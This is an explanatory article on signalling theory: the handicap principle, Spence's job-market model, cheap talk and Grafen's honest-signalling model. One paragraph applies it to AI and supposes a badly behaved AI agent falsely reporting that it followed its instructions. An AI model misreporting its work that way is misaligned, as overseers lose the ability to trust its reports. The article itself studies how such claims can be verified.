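# The handicap principle and costly signals of AI trustworthiness

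## Why a signal from an interested party needs support

The handicap principle is a hypothesis in evolutionary biology about why animals can often rely on one another's signals. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed it in 1975, arguing that a display such as the peacock's tail is convincing because it burdens the bird that carries it. Biologists have disputed the idea ever since. Most textbooks on animal behaviour teach it, but Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that it is wrong. The dispute is part of signalling theory, in which biologists, economists and political scientists study how anyone can learn a hidden fact from a party with an interest in misreporting it. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers want governments and the public to believe they are being careful.

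A signaller knows something about itself that a receiver would like to know before deciding how to act. This hidden property, such as strength, need, skill or trustworthiness, is the signaller's type, which biologists usually call its quality. A signal is an act or feature that exists because of its effect on receivers, and it is honest if a receiver can correctly infer the type from it. The signaller need not intend to send it, just as a peacock does not plan its tail. A cue also carries information, but it did not arise to inform anyone. For example, the carbon dioxide in a sleeper's breath is a cue that a mosquito uses to find the sleeper.

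Honest signals are puzzling when the interests of the two parties conflict. Suppose peahens prefer vigorous males, and a sickly male could grow a splendid tail at no cost. Sickly males would then grow splendid tails too, and a peahen who chose by tail would do no better than one who chose at random. Penn and Számadó ask what prevents poor-quality males from cheating.

### When talk is enough

Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing, whether it is true or false. It can still be believable when the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, that is hiring a worker, Sally, for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Rayco thinks her ability is equally likely to be high or low. It gains 1 if a high-ability Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability Sally gets the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch.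 Suppose Sally also gains nothing from a mismatch, but gains 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high and 1 from the undemanding job if it is low. Rayco can then just ask Sally about her ability, because a lie would put her in a job she does not want.

In a variant of this example with one number changed, the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot monitor performance well, so the job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. If Rayco took her word, a low-ability Sally would claim high ability and get 2 instead of 1. Both types would then make the same claim, so Rayco would learn nothing from it. Rayco therefore does best to ignore the claim, rely on its prior beliefs, and give everyone the undemanding job, for an expected gain of 1.5 rather than the 0.5 it would expect from the demanding job. That is less than the 2 it would expect with full information. A high-ability Sally loses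 more, getting 0 instead of 2 even though she told the truth.

So the temptation facing low types does its damage to high types, who would pay something for a way to prove themselves.

Between these extremes, talk can carry rough information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who wants to exaggerate somewhat. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the sender wants to seem 0.1 better than she is and dislikes missing that target in either direction. Precise reports aren't credible, because every sender would add a little, but crude ones can be. If the only meaningful statements are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", the receiver acts on the average of each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose ability is 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3, but 0.65 is further from that target than 0.15 is, so she tells the truth. If senders want to seem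 better by 0.25 or more, even crude reports stop being credible.

When a sender asks for trust, the receiver can usually only trust or not, and every type of sender wants to be trusted. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), part of a graduate course at MIT, lists this among the cases in which cheap talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, such that neither party would gain by changing only its own. It is separating if different types send different signals, so that the receiver can tell them apart, and pooling if all types send the same signal, so that the receiver learns nothing. There are also hybrid equilibria, in which some low types imitate high ones.

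The result concerns a single yes-or-no decision, and talk can still help with other decisions. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller's bare assurance that the goods are worth buying is useless. But the seller doesn't care which one the buyer prefers, so the buyer can believe a statement that one is better than the other. That statement raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

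### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence gave the standard answer to what a high-ability applicant could add to the bare claim. In his model, an employer finds out how much a worker produces only after hiring them. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Schooling doesn't change what either produces, but each unit of it costs a low-ability worker 1 and a high-ability worker one half, counting time and effort as well as money.

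The employer starts by guessing that workers with at least T units of schooling are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, and pays wages to match. Given those wages, no worker has a reason to get any amount of schooling other than zero or exactly T. Each worker compares the wage of 1 without schooling to the wage of 2 minus the cost of T units.

| Threshold T | Low-ability worker's net pay with schooling | High-ability worker's net pay with schooling | Net pay without schooling | Who studies |
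|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | High-ability only |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Nobody |

If the threshold is 0.8, the employer finds that many of its well-paid, schooled recruits produce only 1, and it has to revise its guess. If it is 2.5, nobody studies, and the employer finds that some of the people it pays 1 produce 2. If it is 1.5, its hires confirm the guess. Low-ability workers skip school if 1 > 2 − T, which means T > 1, and high-ability workers attend if 2 − T/2 > 1, which means T < 2. Any threshold T between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker.

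Spence's condition for this result is that the cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with ability. If a unit of schooling cost everybody 1, both kinds of worker would compare 2 − T with 1 and make the same decision. The sorting comes from the difference between the two workers' costs, so the model doesn't quite prove that costly signals are credible, though people often remember it that way. Moving the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs every high-ability worker another 0.4, and the employer learns nothing more.

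The same price can be a heavier burden for one buyer than for another. In *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* (2013), Collins gives the example of a poor buyer who must borrow at high interest and pawn a watch to buy a BMW at the same price as everyone else. Collins also notes that the biologist Alan Grafen arrived at a similar condition for animal signals 17 years after Spence.

A difference in costs is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. Suppose schools sell education only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is too little to deter low-ability workers, and three units cost even high-ability workers more than they would gain from the higher wage. Neither amount separates the two groups, even though education still costs high-ability workers less.

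A signal can also work without benefiting anyone who sends it. Suppose half the workers have high ability. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. In a separating equilibrium, low-ability workers get 1 and high-ability workers net 2 − T/2, which is below 1.5 because the schooling threshold T exceeds 1. Every worker is worse off than without signalling, but no high-ability worker can gain by being the only one to skip school. High-ability workers can benefit from signalling when they are rare. If only one worker in five has high ability, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, while a high-ability worker who meets a threshold of 1.2 nets 1.4.

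The model also has pooling equilibria, and one of them shows that a costly practice may not be evidence of ability. Suppose again that half the workers are able, and that the employer believes applicants with less than 0.4 units of schooling are worth 1, while those with 0.4 or more are a random draw worth 1.5 on average. A low-ability worker who gets 0.4 units of schooling nets 1.1, more than the 1 paid to workers without it. So everyone studies at a cost, and the employer learns nothing. This arrangement is stable, and would be even if schooling cost both kinds of worker the same. In another pooling equilibrium, nobody studies, because the employer already pays unschooled applicants the average and any raise for schooling would be too small to justify its cost. Whatever the employer believes about schooled applicants, it never meets one who could prove it wrong.

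Spence confined the argument to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation. For job seekers, the cost of the signal does the work that the fear of losing a good name does for better-known parties. He also kept apart the attributes that an applicant can alter, which he called signals, and those that an applicant cannot, which he called indices. (Biologists later gave the name "index" to signals that a low-quality animal is unable to produce.)

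### Showing what one is and binding what one will do

The employer in Spence's model wants to know a worker's ability, which is already set by the day of the interview and won't change with anything the worker decides afterwards. Two stags sizing each other up are in much the same position. Each wants to know how strong the other is now, because they would fight now.

A claim of restraint is harder to support because it concerns future occasions, when the temptation may be greater than it is today. The signaller may also have changed by then, for example if it has new owners or a close rival. A receiver therefore needs to find out both what the signaller is like now and what would hold it to its word later. A commitment is an act that helps hold the signaller to its word by changing what it can do, or will want to do, when the time comes.

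Farrell and Rabin's two tests for promises follow this division. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker gains by keeping it. Their example of a promise that fails both tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which Susan and Roberto share a project. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Whatever she plans to do, Susan wants Roberto to believe she will work hard. If he does believe it, she still gains by slacking, so her promise gives him no reason to trust her.

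In a stag hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 each, and two who both go after rabbits get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the one who hunts rabbits gets 8. If Artemis says that she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to keep her word. But Artemis would want to be believed even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a statement is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate.

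Political scientists have applied the same division to governments. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes leaders who sink costs, by paying up front for something like a troop mobilisation, from leaders who tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if they later back down. Sunk costs are gone whatever the leader does next, so they can only reveal how much the leader cares, whereas tying hands makes backing down less attractive. In Fearon's model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

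*International Institutions* (Martin 2010), a draft that became a journal article in 2017, puts both devices into one model and shows why restraint can need the two together. A state chooses whether to join an institution, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with that state. As an illustration, mutual cooperation might be worth 5 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one, while either kind can get 6 by cheating a partner who cooperates. Without the institution, both kinds cheat. If the institution fines members 3 for cheating, cheating brings in only 3. The reliable state then cooperates, since 5 is more than 3, but the unreliable state still cheats, since 3 is more than 2. If joining is free, both kinds join and the partner cannot tell them apart.

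With an entry fee of 4, the unreliable state stays out, since it would pay 4 to gain 3, while the reliable state joins, since it pays 4 to gain 5. The fee has to be between 3 and 5, as a lower one would let cheats in and a higher one would keep everybody out. The fee would be useless without the fine, because then even the reliable state would join and cheat. A fine of 5 could work without a fee, as even the unreliable state would be better off cooperating, but Martin thinks that international institutions can seldom punish so heavily. As evidence, she cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time.

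It can be hard to tell from outside whether a commitment screens those who make it or binds them. Martin reviews a study by Jana von Stein of the states that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency practices. Von Stein found that the rule only screened states, because those that could easily comply signed up and signing did little to constrain them further. Yoram Haftel's study of investment treaties, by contrast, found that foreign investment responded to treaties that both governments had ratified but not to those they had only signed, which suggests that investors cared about the binding.

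The same problem arises with AI. A developer says that it will hold back a dangerous model, or stop if its tests go badly. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, reports that it has followed its instructions and will continue to do so. A careless developer or a badly behaved agent can say the same things, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that observers may reasonably doubt both that such claims are true and that they will stay true. He wants outsiders to have good reason to believe that a developer plans no harm, and to be able to see early enough to act if its plans change. Rivals would benefit too, because a company or government that knows others are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners. Farrell and Rabin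 define cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and impossible to verify, and each proposed remedy changes at least one of those properties. Developers can spend money on safety or give up capability by limiting or withholding a model, so that the claim is no longer costless. They can post bonds, buy insurance or accept liability, so that they lose something if the claim turns out false. Or they can admit auditors and submit to technical verification, such as the tracking of computing power, so that outsiders can check the claim.

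## Zahavi's handicap principle and its rejection by the first models

Darwin explained the peacock's tail by supposing that peahens prefer showy males, but he had no good explanation for that preference. The geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed one in 1930. A preference for long tails might begin because long-tailed males happen to be healthier, and then reinforce itself. Once many females like long tails, a female who picks a long-tailed mate will have sons that the next generation of females will like. By then the tail need not indicate anything else about the male.

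Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, doubted that such a preference could last. A peahen can also judge a male by his voice, colour and movements. If tails no longer indicated health, females who chose by tail would get worse mates than females who chose by these other traits, and the preference would die out. So a lasting preference must help females find better males.

Zahavi proposed that the ornament works as a test. A peacock's plumes make him easier for predators to see and may slow his escape, so a male who survives with them has come through a danger that a plain male never faced. The plain male may be just as vigorous, but a peahen cannot tell. A larger ornament is a harsher test, so fewer feeble males remain among those that bear it. Zahavi also thought the test was hard to fake. If a harmless marker merely happened to accompany a gene for vigour, a mutation could give the marker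 to feeble males too, whereas a feeble male who acquires a dangerous ornament is likely to die because of it.

Darwin and Fisher both noticed that ornaments endanger their owners, but they regarded the danger as a by-product. Zahavi thought the danger was what made ornaments useful. He pointed to displays that seem riskier than they need to be. Warblers leave cover to sing, and in species whose males gather to display, they dance in the open at the same spots every day. If these displays served only to show females where the males were, they could have evolved to be safer, just as many alarm calls have evolved to spare the caller energy and risk.

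Zahavi expected each handicap to test something that matters to the female. Kittiwakes, for example, fight ferociously for nest sites in the middle of the colony even when well-protected sites are empty. He suggested that these fights show a mate how well a bird can compete for food. He offered such cases as illustrations and said plainly that they were not proof.

He also acknowledged that a male's handicap disadvantages the female even as it informs her about his quality. Her mate may give her less help, and her sons may inherit the handicap. She would do better with an equally good male who had no plumes, if she could recognise one. The preference can last only while the assurance benefits her more than the handicap harms her and her offspring. Zahavi did not try to calculate whether it ever does.

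### The models of 1976 to 1978

The British biologist John Maynard Smith tried to model the principle in *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle* (1976). His model has three genes. One makes both sexes more vigorous, one gives males a tail, and one makes females mate only with tailed males. The table shows each kind of male's chance of surviving to breed, relative to 1 for a vigorous male without a tail. Being feeble lowers this chance by s and having a tail lowers it by t, while u measures how much more a tail lowers it for a feeble male than for a vigorous one. The last two columns use s = 0.4 and t = 0.2 as an example.

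| Male | Chance of surviving | If u = 1 | If u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigorous, plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vigorous, tailed | 1 − t | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feeble, plain | 1 − s | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Feeble, tailed | (1 − s)(1 − ut) | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Suppose vigorous and feeble males are born in equal numbers. If u is 1, vigorous males make up 62.5% of both the plain and the tailed survivors. Every tailed survivor has passed a test, but the tail gives a female no further evidence of his vigour, because it has killed the same fraction of both kinds. If u is 3, vigorous males make up 77% of the tailed survivors. Surviving with a tail is therefore stronger evidence of vigour than surviving without one only if the tail kills a larger fraction of feeble males than of vigorous ones. Zahavi assumed this when he wrote that only the best males could sustain the plumes.

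Even when a tail indicates vigour, a female may not benefit from choosing it. When u = 3, a tailed male is 14 percentage points more likely to be vigorous than a plain male. Suppose that the female doesn't carry the tail gene, whichever male she mates with, and that each offspring has an even chance of inheriting each of its father's genes. Of every 100 offspring, about 7 more inherit vigour from a tailed father than would from a plain one, which saves about 3 lives. But 25 of the 50 sons inherit the tail, which kills at least 5 of them. If daughters grew tails too, the tail would kill at least 10 of the 100 offspring.

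Penn and Számadó report that in another early model, by Davis and O'Donald (1976), choosy females lost out because their offspring carried the costly trait, and any initial advantage soon disappeared. One general reason such an advantage fades is that choosing vigorous mates only helps while males differ in heritable vigour, and selection tends to remove those differences.

Maynard Smith gave the idea a better chance by assuming that only males bear the handicap. Peahens don't have long tails, so the daughters of a peahen who chose a long-tailed mate could inherit his vigour without being burdened by a long tail. Zahavi had not made this point, and Maynard Smith thought it might save the argument.

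He then had to separate Zahavi's process from Fisher's. When he started his simulation with a fifth of the females choosy and u at 1, both the tail and the preference spread if t was 0.2 or less, and both declined if it was 0.3 or more. The tail carries no information when u is 1, so tailed males spread through Fisher's process, because many females already wanted them. To remove that effect, Maynard Smith started again with one choosy female in a thousand, too few to give tailed males a noticeable advantage. He tried a wide range of values for s, t and u, and the tail and the preference declined every time.

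Maynard Smith got a different result only when he stopped sons from inheriting the tail. In this variant, males grew tails only if they had one copy of each version of the tail gene. When both versions were equally common, tailed fathers were no more likely than plain ones to have tailed sons. The preference then spread whenever u was above 1. A female could therefore benefit from the information a tail carried, as long as choosing a tailed male didn't make her sons more likely to have tails. He called this "special pleading" because it required vigour to run in families while tails did not.

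Bell's (1978) third model also found that the handicap did not work by itself, although it could alter the course of Fisher's process. Penn and Számadó take the three models as a refutation of the survival test. Biologists now call this version the fixed handicap because a male who inherits it grows it regardless of his condition.

Later modellers found exceptions. Pomiankowski (1987), in *Sexual Selection*, showed that the fixed handicap can drive ornaments and preferences to extremes if the tail kills different fractions of vigorous and feeble males. But Penn and Számadó note that in his model the ornament cannot spread unless enough females already prefer it, which fits the decline Maynard Smith saw when he began with very few choosy females. Siller (1997), in *Strategically Developed Phenotypes and the Evolution of Signals*, built three models in which the fixed handicap works without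 Fisher's process, under assumptions Siller considered reasonable. The early models are better read as showing that the survival test often fails, not that it never works.

Richard Dawkins made a simpler objection in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that if females prefer males because they are handicapped, selection should produce males with one leg and one eye. Zahavi's paper contains part of an answer, since he required the burden to test something relevant and to harm the female less than the assurance benefited her. Having one-eyed sons would be a large harm to accept in return for knowing that their father was tough. But this answer means that being a burden is not enough to make a trait attractive, and it leaves open which burdens are worth having.

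### The letter of 1977

Zahavi replied to the modellers in a short letter, *The Cost of Honesty* (Zahavi, 1977). He supposed that every male in a population has the ornament but grows it to a size that suits his condition. Young, weak and non-breeding animals often grow small ornaments or none, as with deer antlers. He added that an ornament of a given size probably burdens a vigorous male less than a feeble one. A mutant who grew a larger ornament than his condition could support would suffer heavily for it, and selection would remove him.

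Suppose a long tail brings any male three extra offspring by attracting mates, but also shortens his life, so that a vigorous male loses one offspring and a feeble male loses four. Growing a long tail then gives vigorous males a net gain of two offspring and feeble males a net loss of one. If males can adjust their tails to their condition, only vigorous males will grow long ones, and females can rely on tail length as a sign of vigor even though no feeble male has died of a long tail. In Spence's model, workers sort themselves by schooling in the same way.

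| | Surviving a test (1975) | Adjusting the display (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Who grows a large ornament | Any male that inherits it | Males in good condition |
| What happens to feeble males | Those with the ornament tend to die | They grow a small one or none |
| Why a large ornament indicates vigour | Few feeble bearers are still alive | It would cost a feeble male more than he would gain |
| What a son inherits | The burden itself | A tendency to match the ornament to his condition |
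| Cost to the population | High, because deaths do the sorting | Possibly very small |

The row on inheritance is the most relevant to the early models. A choosy female's feeble son no longer has to carry his father's tail, so judging males by their tails does less harm to her offspring. Zahavi also pointed out that a male's present condition may matter to a female whatever his genes. If he will help raise the young, she gains from choosing a healthy male even in a population with little genetic variation.

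Zahavi did not present any of this as a change of mind, and in the letter he also defended the survival test. He imagined a gene with two versions, A and a, for which animals with one copy of each do best and animals with two copies of a cannot breed successfully. The best animals carry both versions, so they keep producing some infertile offspring, and selection never eliminates the differences between mates. A marker that killed the infertile type and only slightly harmed the others would then be a reliable guide, because it would work as the same survival test he described in 1975.

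### What Maynard Smith had left out

Maynard Smith recalled the dispute in *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*, a 1997 recording for the online archive Web of Stories. He says he persuaded Zahavi to write the 1975 paper because the idea was circulating at meetings and he wanted a published version to examine closely. He describes Zahavi as rejecting mathematical models on principle and trusting only verbal ones.

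In Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle*, Maynard Smith explains where he thinks he went wrong. He says the signal in his own model cost strong and weak males the same, whereas in the model the biologist Alan Grafen published in 1990, it costs weak males more. He compares this to a jeweller who charges a poor suitor more for the same ring. He had left this difference out because he was trying to model what Zahavi said, and he didn't think Zahavi had said it.

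Maynard Smith's memory does not quite match his paper. The term u allowed the tail to be a greater burden to feeble males, and he tried a range of values for it. But males in his model could not adjust the tail to their condition, because any male with the gene grew it, however feeble he was. Maynard Smith also recalls that Zahavi could not tell him which assumption to change. Zahavi had in fact named both the unequal burden and the adjustment in the 1977 letter, though he had not worked out how they fitted together.

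### Waste as a general principle

By 1977, meanwhile, Zahavi had extended his claim to all communication, including signals between species and between the cells of one body. He also used it to explain altruism, language and art. In *The Handicap Principle* (1997), Amotz and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". They held that wasting something proves that the signaller had it to begin with.

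The handicap principle is hard to reconcile with ordinary natural selection, which favours animals that get the same result for less. Zahavi therefore proposed a separate process, signal selection, which favours waste in signals while natural selection favours efficiency in everything else. Penn and Számadó object that he never explained how signal selection works. If a tail's extra burden brings a male enough mates to leave him with more offspring overall, ordinary selection can account for it. Siller, who defended the survival test, also found no theoretical justification for separating signal selection from natural selection.

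Useful spending can also prove wealth. A man who spends a pile of banknotes on a new roof shows that he had them, just as he would by burning them. Penn and Számadó make a similar point against the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that the rich display their status through wasteful consumption. Veblen did not explain why they couldn't display it just as well by buying useful things that the poor cannot afford.

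The principle also does not cover every honest signal, since cheap talk like Sally's can be believable. Zahavi answered that all communication involves some conflict of interest, but in Crawford and Sobel's model cheap talk can still be informative when the conflict is small.

Through all this Zahavi also kept his idea of 1977. In 1987 he wrote that a reliable signal costs a cheat more than it costs an honest signaller, and many biologists came to understand the handicap principle this way. *Secondary sexual ornaments as signals* (Lotem, 1993) states the principle in this form and does not mention a special selection for waste. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) notes that some authors redefined the principle to match Grafen's model, but that Zahavi did not. The shared name made it easy to count support for one idea as support for the other. Grafen announced that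 he had vindicated Zahavi, and Dawkins, in a passage quoted in Discover's *Math convinces Dawkins*, wrote that "now we all have to change our minds". But the males in Grafen's model adjust their displays to their quality, as in the letter of 1977, and the model does not support the survival test that Maynard Smith had rejected.

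## Grafen's model of signals that cost low-quality signallers more

Zahavi's 1977 letter described males who match their ornaments to their condition, but it did not show that this arrangement would last. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) treated it as a game in which males can vary how much they advertise and females can vary how they interpret the advertising. He asked whether the two can reach an honest equilibrium.

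### How the model works

Each male has a quality q, which he cannot change and females cannot see. He advertises at some level a, such as the length of his tail, which females see exactly. A female infers a perceived quality p from this level. A male's strategy is a rule, A(q), that gives an advertising level for each quality he might have, and a female's strategy is a rule, P(a), that gives a perceived quality for each advertising level she might see. In Grafen's sense, a male knows his own quality if a mutation could make his advertising depend on it.

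A male's fitness, roughly the number of offspring he can expect, is w(a, p, q). A female who takes a male of quality q for one of quality p loses D(q, p), which is zero if she is right and positive if she is wrong in either direction. The two rules are stable together if they meet two conditions:

- No male can do better by advertising at a different level, given how females interpret it: w(A(q), P(A(q)), q) ≥ w(a, P(a), q) for every q and every a.
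- No female can reduce her average loss, taken over all the males in the population, by interpreting advertising differently.

A male who advertises by growing a slightly longer tail loses some fitness because the tail endangers him. He breaks even if females raise their opinion of him enough to make up for the loss. Grafen's key condition for better males to advertise more is that a better male needs a smaller rise in opinion to break even.

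Let w1 be the change in a male's fitness per unit of extra advertising when the quality females perceive stays the same, and w2 the change per unit of extra perceived quality when advertising stays the same. Since w1 is negative and w2 is positive, the break-even rise is −w1/w2. The condition is that −w1/w2 falls as q rises or, equivalently, that w1/w2 rises towards zero. It holds if, for example, extra advertising reduces a worse male's fitness more, while extra perceived quality increases a better male's fitness at least as much as a worse male's.

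Grafen used this condition to construct a stable pair of rules. Females' estimate of a male's quality, P(a), rises with his advertising level, a, at the rate P′(a) = −w1/w2, calculated for a male whose true quality is P(a). This is the break-even rate for that male, so he gains nothing by advertising slightly more or slightly less. A worse male at the same level would need a larger rise to break even, so he does better to advertise less, while a better male would need a smaller rise, so he does better to advertise more. Each male therefore ends up advertising at the level that reveals his quality.

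The equation gives only the slope of the females' rule, so the rule also needs a starting point. Grafen assumed that the worst male advertises at the minimum level and that females recognise him as the worst.

Grafen then argued the converse, which is his main result. In any stable pair of rules where better males advertise more and every male gains from being judged better, the signals must be honest. Extra advertising must also be costly, and costlier for worse males, as measured by the break-even rise.

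The proof assumes an equilibrium in which better males advertise more. Each level of advertising then corresponds to one quality, and females read it correctly because those who misread it do worse. A male who advertised slightly more would therefore pass for a slightly better male, which would benefit him. But at equilibrium he can't gain overall by doing this, so the extra advertising must reduce his fitness at least as much as the females' better opinion of him raises it. The slightly better male does advertise at that higher level, and he benefits overall from doing so. The loss from the extra advertising must therefore be larger, relative to the gain, for the worse male.

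This result assumes a system in which advertising already increases with quality, so it does not show that such a system will arise. *Simple signaling games of sexual selection (Grafen's revisited)* (Bernhard and Hamelin, 2014) presents versions of the model that also have an equilibrium in which females accept every male and no male advertises.

### An example with numbers

In Grafen's worked example, q is a male's chance of surviving if he advertises at the minimum level of 1. If he advertises at level a, his chance is q^a, so a male of quality 0.4 who advertises at level 2 survives with probability 0.16. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to p^r, where p is the quality females attribute to him and r measures how choosy they are, roughly as if each took the best of r + 1 males. His fitness is therefore w = p^r q^a.

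Here the break-even rise is −(p ln q)/r. Suppose r is 3 and females currently take a male's quality to be 0.4. For more advertising to break even, perceived quality would have to rise at a rate of about 0.21 per unit of advertising for a male whose true quality is 0.2, 0.12 for one of quality 0.4, and 0.03 for one of quality 0.8. Under the females' rule, it rises at a rate of 0.12 at that point, so only the male of quality 0.4 has no reason to change how much he advertises.

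If a0 is the minimum level of advertising and q0 is the quality of the worst male, solving the equation for P(a) and turning it round gives the males' rule:

A(q) = a0 − r ln(ln q / ln q0)

With q0 = 0.2, r = 3 and a0 = 1, males of quality 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 advertise at levels of 1, about 2.7 and about 6.9. The table shows the fitness, in ten-thousandths, that each male would have if he advertised at his own level or at one of the others'.

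| Male's quality | Chance of surviving at his own level | Fitness at level 1 (taken for 0.2) | Fitness at level 2.7 (taken for 0.4) | Fitness at level 6.9 (taken for 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | **16** | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 32 | **54** | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 64 | 351 | **1,091** |

Every male does best at the signal level for his own quality. A male of quality 0.4 who signalled as strongly as a male of quality 0.8 would attract eight times as many mates if he survived, but his chance of surviving would fall from about 9% to less than 0.2%.

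The best and worst males survive about equally often, even though the best advertise at 6.9 and the worst at 1, so comparing their survival would not show that advertising is dangerous. Grafen warned against looking for a signal's cost this way, because at equilibrium the size of the signal and the male's quality, attractiveness and net fitness all rise together. To find the cost, a biologist would have to alter individual males' displays and see how the males fared.

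Whether advertising is "costlier for worse males" can depend on whether the loss in survival is measured as a proportion or in percentage points. Suppose that males of quality 0.2 and 0.8 are both advertising at 2.7 and each adds another 0.1. The worse male loses 15% of his remaining chance of survival and the better male loses only 2%. But the worse male had almost no chance left to lose, so in percentage points the better male loses more, about 1.2 against 0.2. Only the better male gains from the extra advertising, partly because he benefits more, being more likely to live to enjoy the extra mates. Bernhard and Hamelin make the same point with two models of their own, in both of which better males signal more. In one, a unit of signal reduces every male's survival by the same amount, and in the other it reduces better males' survival by more.

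Choosier females make males advertise more. If r is 4 instead of 3, the male of quality 0.8 advertises at 8.9 and his chance of surviving drops to 0.14.

The quality of the worst male, q0, also matters, which Grafen had not expected. If q0 is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the male of quality 0.8 advertises at 9.6 and survives with probability 0.12. If q0 is one in a million, he advertises at 13.4 and survives with probability 0.05. As q0 approaches zero, his advertising rises slowly but without limit. Grafen gave two reasons. Each male has to advertise enough that the male just below him doesn't gain by imitating him, so adding worse males at the bottom makes every male above them advertise more. And males with very poor prospects advertise recklessly, which forces all the others to advertise more.

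Bernhard and Hamelin think that this unlimited growth is an artifact. In Grafen's formula, the survival that a male loses through extra advertising approaches zero as his quality does, so the worst males lose almost nothing by advertising more. In their alternative model, a signal of size s reduces a male's survival from q to q − s, so even the worst male loses some survival by advertising. Advertising then stays finite even if the worst quality is zero. In the simplest version, with qualities running from 0 to 1, advertising lowers survival by about 0.23 for a male of quality 0.4 and by about 0.60 for a male of quality 0.8. Since that model also has males at every level down to zero, the number of steps can't explain the unlimited growth. Grafen's second reason, that males with nothing to lose are reckless, explains it better.

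Perfect honesty also depends on the simplifying assumption that all males of the same quality face the same costs. Grafen noted that if a few males could advertise at unusually low cost, they would advertise more than their quality warranted. Females would still use the signal as long as these cheats were rare enough. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, proved that a mix of honest males and cheats can be stable, and concluded that signals need only be honest on average. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit, so every $20 bill buys $19 worth of goods. People still accept the bills, but honest holders bear the discount too.

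### Why the model changed opinion

Hurd writes that Zahavi's idea gained wide support only after Grafen showed formally that it could work. In a 2011 abstract listed on PhilArchive, Jonathan Grose describes the principle's fall and rise as a battle between models.

Grafen's model appealed partly because it was general. The proof does not depend on particular formulas for w and D, and he applied the same variables to other animals. For a red deer stag challenging the holder of a harem, q is his energy reserves and a is how strongly he roars. For a nestling, q is how well it is growing and a is how energetically it begs. For an antelope fleeing a lion, q is its athletic ability and a is the height of its jumps, which slow its escape but may persuade the lion to chase another antelope. Grafen remarked that "zoology is not an armchair subject" and did not claim that these explanations were right,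 but he argued that biologists could no longer dismiss them as absurd.

Grafen also addressed Maynard Smith's objection that a choosy female suffers from her mate's handicap. In a second version of the model, females care about a male's chance of survival after advertising has reduced it, so the handicap harms them too. Signals remain honest, but males advertise less. With the same numbers as before, males of quality 0.4 and 0.8 advertise at about 1.5 and 4.4, and the chance of surviving now rises steadily with quality, from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.37.

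Grafen's model did not settle the older dispute about inheritance. The second version has no genes. A companion paper by Grafen includes them, but in its model a male's quality comes from his environment, and females gain from a good mate by having more young. Penn and Számadó point out that this model therefore never tests whether good genes make up for the harm to sons who inherit a costly ornament. They also cite a later model by Nöldeke and Samuelson, which specifies the females' choices more fully and has a signalling equilibrium only if females don't bear the cost of the males' advertising.

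Grafen's model still persuaded influential biologists. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting. W. D. Hamilton proposed the name "Zahavi–Grafen Principle" and gave Grafen much of the credit for clarifying Zahavi's papers. Dawkins wrote that biologists could no longer use common sense to rule out "theories of almost limitless craziness". Penn and Számadó think these endorsements started a bandwagon. They also blame a logical error. Handicap models use costs to explain honesty, and readers took Grafen's model for a handicap model because it also explains honesty and includes costs.

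### The same condition in economics

Economists had known the central condition for years. Spence had required that schooling cost able workers less. In 1979 John Riley extended this to a market with many levels of quality, in which sellers of better goods advertise more and charge more. The assumption he called crucial was that a seller of better goods needs a smaller rise in price to make up for a given increase in the signal. This is Grafen's condition, with price in place of the females' opinion.

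Grafen cited both economists but called Riley's model "fundamentally different", because the buyer pays the price to the seller, whereas a peahen pays the peacock nothing. Penn and Számadó consider the models nearly identical. The payment affects what the buyer gains, but the seller's trade-off keeps sellers from exaggerating, and the peacock faces the same trade-off.

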